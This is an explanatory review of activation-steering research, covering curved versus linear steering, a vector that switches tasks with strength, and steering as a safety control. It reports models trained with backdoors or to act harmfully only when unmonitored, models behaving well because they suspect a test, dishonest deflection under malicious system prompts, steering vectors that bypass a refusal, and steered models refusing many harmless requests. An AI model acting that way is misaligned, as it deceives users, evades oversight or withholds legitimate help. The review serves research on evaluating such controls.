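The researchers plot the growth but don't give a number. A rough calculation shows how it could arise. After the last layer, only a normalisation and a matrix multiplication remain before softmax. If we ignore the normalisation, an activation halfway between two others gives logits halfway between theirs. For two perfect normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100, averaging the logits gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. Pushing the activation in a straight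 line would then do exactly what the researchers wanted.

Now suppose the model also spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all the numbers. Averaging the logits then gives a spread of about 195, compared with about 224 for an even mix of the two original distributions. The spread is this wide because the extra 1% makes numbers near 300 much more likely under the distribution centred on 700, and vice versa. Such a small imperfection could therefore nearly double the spread, even though each original distribution looks almost normal.

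The model also predicts wide distributions without steering. When the mean of a list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Steering along a straight line may produce something like this ordinary uncertainty. The wider spread is a side effect on a second belief, and is quite different from the gibberish that strong steering causes.

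Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the mean and spread combine by addition. They added the shift along one curve to the shift along the other and compared the sum with real activations for lists that differed in both. The sum didn't match those activations, so adding a vector for the mean to a vector for the spread wouldn't reliably produce the intended distribution.

Following a curve doesn't always work either. A second curved path, built from the classifiers' directions, kept the spread steady only for means between 300 and 500.

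### Measuring curvature for traits

*Curveball Steering*, by Shivam Raval and colleagues, looks for curvature in representations of behaviour. It compares two distances between a pair of activations:

distance ratio = (shortest distance along the surface) ÷ (straight-line distance)

On a flat surface the ratio is 1. For two cities on opposite sides of the Earth, it is half the circumference divided by the diameter, or about 1.57.

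To estimate the surface, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders on each concept's activations. A variational autoencoder compresses an activation into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. As the code changes gradually, the rebuilt activation traces a path. The researchers searched for the shortest such path between each of 500 random pairs from each of four concepts: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility, which means willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts.

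A ratio other than 1 can occur even on a flat surface, though Raval and colleagues take it as evidence against a linear geometry. According to their appendix, they measured the distance along the surface between rebuilt activations, but the straight-line distance between codes. If a decoder tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 for every pair even without curvature. Measuring both distances between rebuilt activations would fix this.

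The ratio may also reflect a lack of data. The method increases distances where the autoencoders disagree, which tends to happen where they had few training examples. In the data for these four concepts, each question appears once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that doesn't, with no degrees in between. About half of random pairs contain one activation from each group, so the path between them may have to cross a region with hardly any data. The number lists had nine evenly spaced means, which left much smaller gaps.

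### Steering with a polynomial kernel

Curveball's steering method uses kernel PCA rather than the autoencoders. Kernel PCA expands each activation into a longer list that includes products of its entries, then finds the main directions of variation. The expansion can straighten some curves. For example, points on a circle satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 1, which is the equation of a straight line if the squares are treated as coordinates.

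Writing out the expanded list would take far too much memory, so the method uses a polynomial kernel, a formula that gives the dot product of two expanded lists directly from the original activations x and y:

k(x, y) = (x · y + c)ᵖ

Here c is a constant, and the power p is usually 2 or 3. Steering then takes four steps for each new token:

1. **Project.** Convert the activation h into 20 coordinates, written z.
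2. **Shift.** Add αs to z, where s is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average coordinates without the trait to the average with it.
3. **Map back.** Estimate which activation has the shifted coordinates. There is generally no exact answer, so the method uses the training activations to find an approximate one.
4. **Restore the remainder.** Add back the part of h that the 20 coordinates don't capture.

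If B stands for mapping back, the whole operation is

h ← h + B(z + αs) − B(z)

Every token receives the same shift in the 20 coordinates, but the resulting change in the activation can vary in length and direction. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary linear steering.

*FishBack* (2026) objects that methods like this take their geometry from the data rather than the model. A path through regions with many activations is not necessarily the best way to change the model's output.

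### The synthetic test

Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions, and tried to move points from one group to the other. They varied the curvature from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20.

Curveball and linear steering performed similarly at curvatures below 2. At curvatures above about 8, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, and the gap between the methods widened as the strength increased. At curvatures above 10, Curveball's points stayed about three times closer to the training data than linear steering's. Across all combinations of curvature and strength, Curveball came about as close to the centre of the target group as linear steering, or closer, in 72.9% of cases.

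The comparison favours Curveball because the linear push stays the same while the sphere shrinks. The sphere's radius is 10 divided by the curvature, so it falls from 100 to 0.5 as the curvature rises from 0.1 to 20, and the push becomes 200 times larger relative to the sphere. Some of the damage that the researchers attribute to curvature may come from the push being too large.

Curveball could hardly overshoot in this test because it mapped back by taking a weighted average of the training points, which can't lie beyond those points however large α is. Only the restored remainder could move the result further. Vogels and colleagues' method also limits how far a push can go, but it moves activations in a straight line. Comparing Curveball with such a method would show how much of its advantage comes from the limit and how much from the curve.

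### Results for behaviours and tone

Raval and colleagues ran their language-model tests on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini (about 4 billion parameters). For the four behaviours, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a two-option question. For tone, a judge model scored written answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase over the unsteered model, in percentage points for the behaviours and in judge points for tone.

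| Target | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

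Curveball did better than linear steering on seven of the eight behaviour comparisons. On tone, the two methods won about equally often, but linear steering did much better on humour and rudeness in Llama. Since people usually steer a model to change the text it writes, the tone results are more relevant to ordinary use.

Some of the figures for Phi look odd. An increase of 93.4 points in corrigibility means the unsteered model gave the corrigible answer a probability below 7%, which is surprisingly low for a model trained to be a helpful assistant. Phi may rarely have started its reply with either answer letter, in which case some of the gain could come from steering it to answer in the expected format. The average increases of exactly 100 for rudeness and sadness are possible only if every answer went from 0 to 100, so these scores may come from very few answers.

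Linear steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, with gains of at most 2.9 points, but it raised the tone scores by 61 to 90 points. This suggests the strengths tested on the multiple-choice questions were too low. Values of α are also not directly comparable between the two methods, because one applies α to the activation and the other to the 20 coordinates.

The results also don't show how strongly either method can steer a model before its text becomes incoherent. Raval and colleagues report the largest effect on each behaviour without the corresponding coherence score. Tone scores can't replace coherence scores, since the judge in Izawa and colleagues' study still detected humour in incoherent text.

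### Flexibility without curvature

Curveball may also outperform linear steering because it is more flexible. Linear steering stores one vector, while Curveball uses up to about 2,000 training activations to compute a different push for each token. Raval and colleagues also tried many kernel settings for each model and concept, and chose among them by how well each reconstructed the activations. They didn't tune the kernel directly to the steering scores, but linear steering has no comparable settings to tune.

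To explain why Curveball works, the Curveball paper divides the activations for the less corrigible answers into clusters and computes a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one. But this shows only that different activations need different steering vectors, which could be true even if every steering path were straight. The main example is also an awkward choice because it uses corrigibility in Llama, the only behaviour comparison in which linear steering did better than Curveball.

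Raval and colleagues also compared how far Curveball moved each activation with how far that activation was from its partner with the opposite answer. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball won in Llama, close to zero for tone, and −0.42 for corrigibility. They suggest using this correlation to choose between the methods. This criterion fits the Llama results fairly well, but they proposed it after seeing those results. The correlation also concerns the length of the push, which a linear method could adjust for each token without following a curve.

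The results are also uncertain because the models were small. Raval and colleagues used models below about 4 billion parameters because estimating the geometry takes so much computation, and Sarfati and colleagues steered only a 1-billion-parameter model. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, larger models lost less quality under ordinary steering, so a curved method may have less lost quality to recover in them.

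### Finding a curve for release dates

Kernel PCA assumes a particular family of curves. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead fits a flexible curve to labelled examples. The data are 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, half for fitting and half for testing. Modell ran each title, with its creator's name, through Llama 2 7B and recorded the activation at the last token.

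An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also searches for other functions of the year that a linear readout can predict, such as one that is high for the 1970s and low otherwise. For each function f, it looks for weights w and a constant b that make

f(year) ≈ w · h + b

as accurate as possible, with penalties for large weights and for functions that bend sharply. Each new function has to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The probe then finds the direction u in activation space that goes with each function, and adds the parts to get the curve:

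φ(year) = u₁f₁(year) + u₂f₂(year) + …

If the model represented dates on a straight line, a linear readout could predict only the year itself. Modell found several other functions of the year that a linear readout predicted well on the test data, and in layer 16 these functions roughly separated the decades. This is better evidence of curvature than a high distance ratio, because the method could have found a straight line instead.

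Modell then steered the model's answers about release dates by adding αφ(year) to the activation at the last token of the title, with α = 100. The test covered 1,400 works and target years from 1950 to 2020, and measured the probability of an answer within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

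These interventions move activations off the curve. The curve describes how far natural activations lie from their average, so multiplying it by 100 moves an activation about 100 times as far as typical titles differ from each other. Feucht and colleagues also changed Llama's answers with activations far outside its number circles. For short answers like these, choosing the right direction for each value may matter more than staying near natural activations. However, release dates may account for only a small part of each activation, and Modell steered only one token.

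The experiment doesn't show whether the curve is better than a straight line, because Modell compared steered answers only with unsteered ones. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths between the same endpoints, but for days, months, letters and ages rather than traits. The Manifold Probe needs many labelled examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

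Comparing steering methods by their largest effects favours the method that intervenes most strongly. Matching intervention strength is not enough to make the comparison fair. Nguyen and colleagues put several methods on a common scale by their target angle, but two methods can turn an activation by the same angle and have very different effects on behaviour.

A fair comparison would increase each method's strength until both produce the same amount of the behaviour, then compare coherence and side effects. In Llama, linear steering raised power-seeking by at most 16 points and Curveball by 47, so researchers could compare how coherent each method's text is when both raise it by 16 points. If Curveball's text is more coherent there, it is a real improvement, and researchers could then check whether the text is still coherent at 47 points. In Phi, they would first have to try linear steering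 at higher strengths.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It plots average side effects against the strength of the target concept for steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods in two Gemma 2 models. The side effects include losses of fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability, and changes in bias and safety. In both models, no activation steering method produced the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more side effects. Methods that learned their interventions by training generally did better than those that computed them from activation statistics. The study didn't include Curveball, which also computes its interventions from activation statistics.

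Further controls would be needed to separate the effect of curvature from that of flexibility. One would use a different straight vector for each cluster of activations. Another could use ODESteer, a method in Yang and colleagues' study that follows a learned field in many small steps and can change direction along the way. The study also includes a version that takes a single step in the same field, so comparing the two at equal effect would help show whether bending the path is useful. Researchers should also choose the strengths on one set of prompts and test them on another, since picking the best result from many strengths favours noisy methods.

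Curvature in trait representations will be hard to establish without examples of intermediate strength. Raval and colleagues' tone data contain only neutral answers that score 5 to 20 and extreme ones that score 90 to 100. Wei and colleagues' ratings of Conrad's paragraphs, from calm to hurricane, are more suitable. They built their steering vector from only the two extremes, so the other 338 paragraphs could show whether the activations in between follow a straight line.

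## One steering vector that does four different things at four strengths

A single steering vector can make a language model perform any of four unrelated tasks, depending only on the coefficient. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, published this demonstration in November 2026. By contrast, steering in a straight line across the circle of weekdays stayed within one concept, the day of the week. A second experiment produced two vectors that each steer for their own task, but steer for an unrelated third task when added together.

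### How Hewitt trained the vectors

The experiments use common language models and common steering goals, including negative sentiment. A typical prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and steering succeeds if a judge model rates the response as negative. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in an earlier comparison of steering methods, but ordinary responses are already slightly positive, so negative sentiment made a clearer test.

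Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent on a KL-regularised likelihood. An objective of this kind usually has two parts:

loss = −log P(example response | prompt, with αv added) + β × (KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions)

The first part of the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the example response. The second part penalises changes the vector makes to the model's predictions, and β sets the size of the penalty. To fit one direction to four tasks, training has to keep the loss low for four task-coefficient pairs at once.

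In the first experiment, the vector steers for a single, different task at each of the four coefficients. This contradicts intensity as scaling, the part of the linear representation hypothesis in which a longer vector means more of the same concept. The second experiment contradicts the other part, composition as addition, which implies that if v₁ steers for one task and v₂ for another, adding v₁ + v₂ should produce a response that does both.

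### A change of task without a collapse

Collapse also changes what a vector does as the coefficient rises, but the resulting text is useless. Hewitt's vector makes the model perform a different recognisable task at each of four strengths, so a check for repetition would probably find nothing wrong at any of them. Such a vector has a separate usable range for each task.

Researchers therefore can't assume that a result at one coefficient holds at another, even one between two coefficients they have tested. A researcher who found task 1 at α₁ and task 3 at α₃ would have no reason to expect task 2 in between. Coarse sweeps, such as Anthropic's nine steering factors, could miss a behaviour that appears only in a narrow range of coefficients.

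Keeping the coefficient fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because activations vary in length. In the small Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the same coefficient gives a steering vector that is almost twice as strong relative to the activations on generated text as on the prompt. If two behaviours appeared at relative strengths less than a factor of two apart, one coefficient might trigger the first on the prompt and the second on the answer.

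### How strength can select a task

A few neurons are enough to make a response depend on strength. The simplest kind of neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in proportion. Writing this as relu, three such neurons can compute

relu(α − 1) − 2 relu(α − 2) + relu(α − 3)

This function is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, falls back to zero at α = 3 and stays there. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so four groups of three, each with different thresholds, could respond at four different steering strengths.

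In a transformer, steering strength takes effect by changing the angle between the activation and the steering vector. By Liu's formula, relative strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 give angles of about 76°, 63°, 45° and 27°. The next block therefore receives four different inputs, even though the researcher added the same direction each time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that these inputs become almost identical at extreme strengths. Since Hewitt's four coefficients had different effects, at most one of them can be that large.

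*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the transformer's design gives no reason to expect simpler behaviour. Only the step from the last layer to the log-probabilities is close to linear. Steering may work as often as it does because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to additions. The design doesn't guarantee that a model will learn such functions, so researchers have to check case by case.

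### How much a linear model can explain

Hewitt attributes the results to highly non-linear processing of directions. But a linear model can show some of the same behaviour if the steering vector mixes several concepts. Suppose a softmax over three scores gives the probabilities of an ordinary answer, task A and task B. At steering strength α, the ordinary answer scores 0, task A scores −3 + 6α and task B scores −15 + 12α.

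| α | Ordinary answer | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The vector promotes both tasks at every strength, and each task's score changes linearly with the strength α. But a researcher would see the model do task A at α = 1 and task B at α = 3.

Under this explanation, a task that takes over at a higher strength must start out less likely, and an overtaken task can never dominate again. Extending the pattern to four tasks at α = 1, 3, 5 and 7 would require the fourth to have an unsteered probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³. Wider gaps between the strengths would relax this requirement considerably, but four common steering goals still don't fit the pattern easily.

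Plotting the log-odds between two tasks against α would help distinguish between the explanations. In the linear model, the plot is a straight line, like the one Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas over a limited range. If the log-odds rose and then fell, the later layers would have to be treating the same direction differently at different strengths.

The second experiment may also have a linear explanation. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one concept changes others.

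Suppose the three directions are vectors of length 1 at 0°, 60° and 120°. Adding the first and third gives exactly the second. If later layers measure each concept with a dot product, the sum scores 1 for the second concept and only 0.5 for each of the two concepts the researcher added. The sum therefore steers mainly toward the second concept, even though all three concepts are represented as directions.

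The second experiment is weaker evidence of non-linear processing than the first, because gradient descent can search for two directions that overlap this much. Unrelated directions would rarely do so by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiment still shows that a vector's effect on its own doesn't reliably predict its effect when added to another vector.

### Whether the vectors are natural

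The main objection is that Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these properties, and vectors taken from real activations may never behave this way. *Power Steering: Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian* gives some support to this objection, noting that a related method for discovering steering vectors can exploit a model's non-linearities to find directions away from its natural activations.

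Hewitt anticipated the objection and sees no reason to regard difference-of-means or sparse-autoencoder vectors as more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too. For example, the weekdays are represented as seven points around a circle, and their average is the centre, which represents no day. Hewitt also argues that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He challenges anyone who thinks naturalness is decisive to define it in a way that excludes these counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

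The claim about performance has reasonable support, including Yang and colleagues' comparison of methods. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also reports that training can give strong control, but that it requires more tuning and produces less interpretable vectors. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors performed best on most tasks. They compared them with vectors from classifiers and principal components, so their result isn't evidence against Hewitt.

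But a vector can steer well without being natural. Hewitt's stronger point is that the objection needs a definition of "natural". One possible definition is that a vector is natural at a given strength if adding it to ordinary activations produces activations that ordinary text also produces. Researchers could test this at each of the four coefficients with a measure such as Mahalanobis distance. If the vector failed at all four, that would support the objection, though many useful steering vectors might fail too.

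Some trained vectors seem to use mechanisms the model already has. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful options only when a scenario said nobody was monitoring them. A vector trained on one monitored scenario made a model choose harmful options in other monitored scenarios too. A vector that merely fitted one prompt would be unlikely to generalize this way.

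Networks can also learn to use vector length in unexpected ways without anyone designing a vector. Hewitt cites Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences. The networks learned an "onion-like" representation, in which a vector's scale indicates a token's position. Because ordinary training produced this representation, it partly answers the naturalness objection, but these networks were much simpler than language models.

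### Steering success and the model's own concepts

The objection depends on a distinction between vectors that are the model's own representations of a concept and vectors that are merely effective at steering it. We can't tell these apart from behaviour alone because, according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), large families of different vectors at one layer have indistinguishable effects on the model's behaviour.

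*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) describes using optimisation to find hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Each vector made the model write code, even in reply to a question about building a bomb. The vectors can't all lie close to a single "code" direction. The squared cosines between 800 orthogonal vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Either a tiny push along that direction is enough to make the model write code, or many different directions can produce the same behaviour.

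Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested the link more directly, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model. If a vector represents a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the matching one. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because it uses only positive amounts of its features, while a steering vector may be a difference that needs negative amounts.

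These results weaken the naturalness objection because they make it hard to show that ordinary steering vectors are the model's own concepts. They also weaken Hewitt's case against the hypothesis, whose two claims are about features. If a vector can steer for a task without being the model's representation of it, Hewitt's vectors may not be features.

How much the experiments refute thus depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location, the feature and the evaluation data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Hewitt's first experiment shows that it is unsafe in general to treat a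 steering vector and all its positive multiples as one concept, as people often do when they talk about "directions".

### Ordinary vectors at different strengths

Vectors computed from real activations can also change their effect with strength, though the known examples are milder. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' vector for evil made the text only cold or sad at lower strengths, and Lu and colleagues got mystical prose when they steered strongly away from the assistant persona. Unlike the four unrelated tasks, these effects are related to the original concept, or could at least be side effects of it.

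Such shifts could occur because a steering vector mixes several factors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that experiments overwhelmingly support the linear view, but warns that a vector computed from a limited set of examples may include other factors that occur alongside the target. One factor could then dominate at low strength and another at high strength, as in the table.

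There is also evidence that a neuron's effect can stay the same as strength increases. Liu's language neuron kept producing Chinese from its trigger to the collapse, though Liu chose it because it worked, so it may be unusually stable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron's natural output added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. That result concerns natural strengths, because the tests switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

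Adding steering vectors is less dependable, even when the vectors are ordinary. Postmus and Abreu (2024) represented each steering goal as an ellipsoidal region of activation space and found that combining these regions worked better than adding steering vectors. Sarfati and colleagues' shifts for the mean and spread of a list of numbers also didn't combine additively. In both cases the sum performed its intended task poorly, which is a smaller failure than steering the model toward an unrelated third task.

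Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but we don't yet know how often typical vectors don't. A good way to find out would be to score the answers at every coefficient for all fifty of Bas and Novak's behaviours, instead of only the intended one. This would reveal any vector that switches from one behaviour to another while the text is still coherent.

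## Attempts to use steering as a safety control

Developers could use steering to make a deployed model safer, for example by making it more honest or quicker to refuse dangerous requests. They could also use it in evaluations before release to make a model treat a test as real, so that testers see how it would act with actual users.

The developer of a deployed model chooses the steering strength in advance, and nobody reads most of the model's answers. If the usable range of strengths is narrow, a small error leaves the model either unprotected or damaged. If the range shifts between prompts, any fixed strength is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, and attackers can reword a request until the steering no longer stops it. If no strength is usable, the developer has to give up either the protection or the quality of the text.

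Testers have more freedom, because they can try many strengths and discard garbled answers. If the range of usable strengths is narrow, they mostly lose time. It is more serious if the range shifts between prompts, because the answers they keep may come mainly from prompts on which steering had little effect. If no strength works, the results can mislead testers in either direction. At low strength the model still treats the prompt as a likely test and may behave well for that reason, while at high strength it may behave badly only because steering has damaged it.

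### Clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

An early deployment experiment, from 2024, found a narrow range of useful steering strengths. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues recorded which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a firebomb. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team clamped candidates from this set on 250 other prompts and kept the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests. Answers generally did not begin to change until the clamp value exceeded 10. They chose 10 as the best balance and 12 for the most refusals, and compared both with a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before responding.

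| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
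| Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate for harmful requests on Wild Guard by about 5 percentage points. It also increased the refusal rate for harmless requests by 28 points and halved accuracy in maths. Raising the clamp value by only about a fifth was therefore enough to go from little effect to severe damage.

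O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals don't explain its lower test scores. Steering also impaired something the model needs for arithmetic and recall. Goodfire's Auto Steer caused a similar drop in Llama models' MMLU scores, with steering requests unrelated to refusal.

The system prompt left the benchmark scores almost unchanged and stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than either clamp value did. But it caught far fewer of the harmful single requests, and it made the model refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for safe things, such as how to kill a Python process.

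### Steering against sycophancy

Two years later, steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, produced results that were no more encouraging. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that store memories of earlier conversations. A stored memory can contain a false belief, which the model may repeat back to the user instead of correcting.

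The researchers built a steering vector for each of four models from 100 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer that endorsed a user's mistake and one that corrected it. They scaled each vector to length 1, added it at three neighbouring layers and tried ten coefficients from −6 to 30, with negative values pushing against sycophancy.

The models broke down at very different steering coefficients, Mistral 7B at 6 in both directions and Llama 3.1 8B at 20. The researchers based their claims on coefficients up to 2.5 for Mistral, 6 for Llama and 28 for the Qwen and Phi models. Mistral would have broken down at the setting used for Qwen. All the vectors had length 1, so the difference must come from the models' activation lengths or from how much disturbance they tolerate.

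Llama's best result came from combining a coefficient of −1.5 with a filter on the stored memories. Sycophancy fell from 35.8% to 31.3%, averaged over three judge models, and accuracy hardly changed. But the fall was not statistically significant under any of the judges, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.63. Of 600 comparisons between negative coefficients and no steering, across all the models, none showed a significant reduction after correction for the number of tests, and two showed significant increases.

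The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Llama improved by less than five points with the filter, but with only about 150 questions, each sycophancy rate is uncertain by about eight points. The test also included only three negative coefficients, one of which broke Mistral, so it could have missed a useful setting between −2.5 and −6.

Even a significant reduction might not have meant less sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length or check whether the steered models still agreed with users who were right. They cite work by Matthew Buchan, who found that an anti-sycophancy direction can also suppress agreement with true statements.

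The memory filter did better. A separate language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the filter then keeps, rewrites or drops it according to a fixed table. Without any steering, the filter reduced sycophancy about objective facts in all four models, and the reduction was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge. It also kept Llama's accuracy at 44%, compared with 13.5% when the researchers deleted every memory. The filter works on the text before the model reads it, so it has no steering coefficient that could be set wrongly.

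### Switching off backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. People who download modified models from strangers can't easily tell whether they contain a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 such models with up to 8 billion parameters.

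The main steering direction came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe was built from six questions that Anthropic had published in a post on catching "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours of this kind. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, so any success probably came from disturbing the model in general. No single intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction that helps detect a hidden state may not change that state when used for steering.

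A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes the same obstacle for deceptive models. A difference-of-means vector requires examples of the model revealing its deception, and researchers may not know a single prompt that produces one. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem, but their dictionaries may not contain the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features.

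Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Izawa and colleagues had seen this with personas, where MMLU scores held steady while the text became incoherent. This matters more in a safety control, because a developer who checked only such scores could release a model that can no longer write coherent answers.

### Honesty and compassion over several turns

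The strongest evidence in favour of steering comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which Niklas Herbster and colleagues published in April 2026. They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B while a malicious system prompt instructed the models to be dishonest or dismissive. In the honesty scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt instructs it to deflect, and then the person affected asks about it. An answer that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest.

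For each trait, the researchers trained a classifier on the average activations of honest and dishonest answers, or compassionate and dismissive ones, to 50 prompts. The classifier supplies a steering direction v of length 1 and a boundary m between the two kinds of activation. If ρ is a token's position along v, they compared three ways of steering:

- **Fixed:** add the same vector to every token.
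- **Target:** if ρ < m, move the token to a set value s on the good side. Otherwise do nothing.
- **Mirror:** if ρ < m, add 2α(m − ρ)v, which at α = 1 reflects the token across the boundary. Otherwise do nothing.

Suppose the dishonest average is −2, the honest average is 10 and the boundary is 4. Fixed steering at α = 1 adds 12, the gap between the averages. With the target set at the honest average, three tokens would move as follows.

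| Position before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 15.9 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Fixed steering pushes all three tokens past the honest average, including one that was already on the honest side. Mirror steering barely moves a token near the boundary.

#### Single answers

For each method, Herbster and colleagues tried many layers and coefficients and kept the setting that produced the most of the trait while preserving at least 90% of normal coherence. A judge model scored the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. In Llama, honesty reached between about 62 and 77, depending on the method, with coherence between 87 and 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. These scores are probably a little optimistic because they come from the same sweep used to choose the settings.

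All three methods worked at their best settings, but fixed steering had a much smaller margin for error. Its effect on compassion peaked at layer 29, and at high coefficients coherence dropped severely beyond layer 30. Fixed steering also lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, even at the settings chosen to protect coherence.

Mirror steering preserved these abilities best. Target steering nearly matched it, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that model, activations from questions unrelated to honesty fall near the boundary or on its dishonest side. Target steering moves each of those on the dishonest side all the way to the honest value, whereas mirror steering gives most of them only a small push. A conditional method can therefore still alter unrelated inputs when its classifier misclassifies them.

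#### Longer conversations

Very few steering studies examine more than one reply. Here, a second, unsteered copy of the model played the user. It probed the assistant about a concealed failure in 20 conversations of five turns and played a person in distress in 40 conversations of ten turns.

All three methods maintained the intended trait to the end, but they differed in how much repetition they produced. The researchers measured repetition as the share of sentences that closely resembled an earlier one and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both measures rise in any long conversation, so the researchers compared the steered conversations with unsteered ones. Fixed steering produced the most repetition and mirror steering the least. In the conversations about distress, coherence under fixed steering declined over the ten turns. In the honesty conversations, repetition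 under mirror steering stayed close to that of the honest, unsteered model.

The judge's coherence score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so an assistant that keeps repeating the same well-written reply can still score well. A developer who tested only single replies would probably underestimate the harm that fixed steering does in a real conversation.

#### Other sources of dishonesty

A model can lie for reasons other than a system prompt, so the researchers reused the Llama honesty vector, without recomputing it, in four other settings. Three of them have a direct comparison with the unsteered model.

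| Test | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| The same benchmark, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
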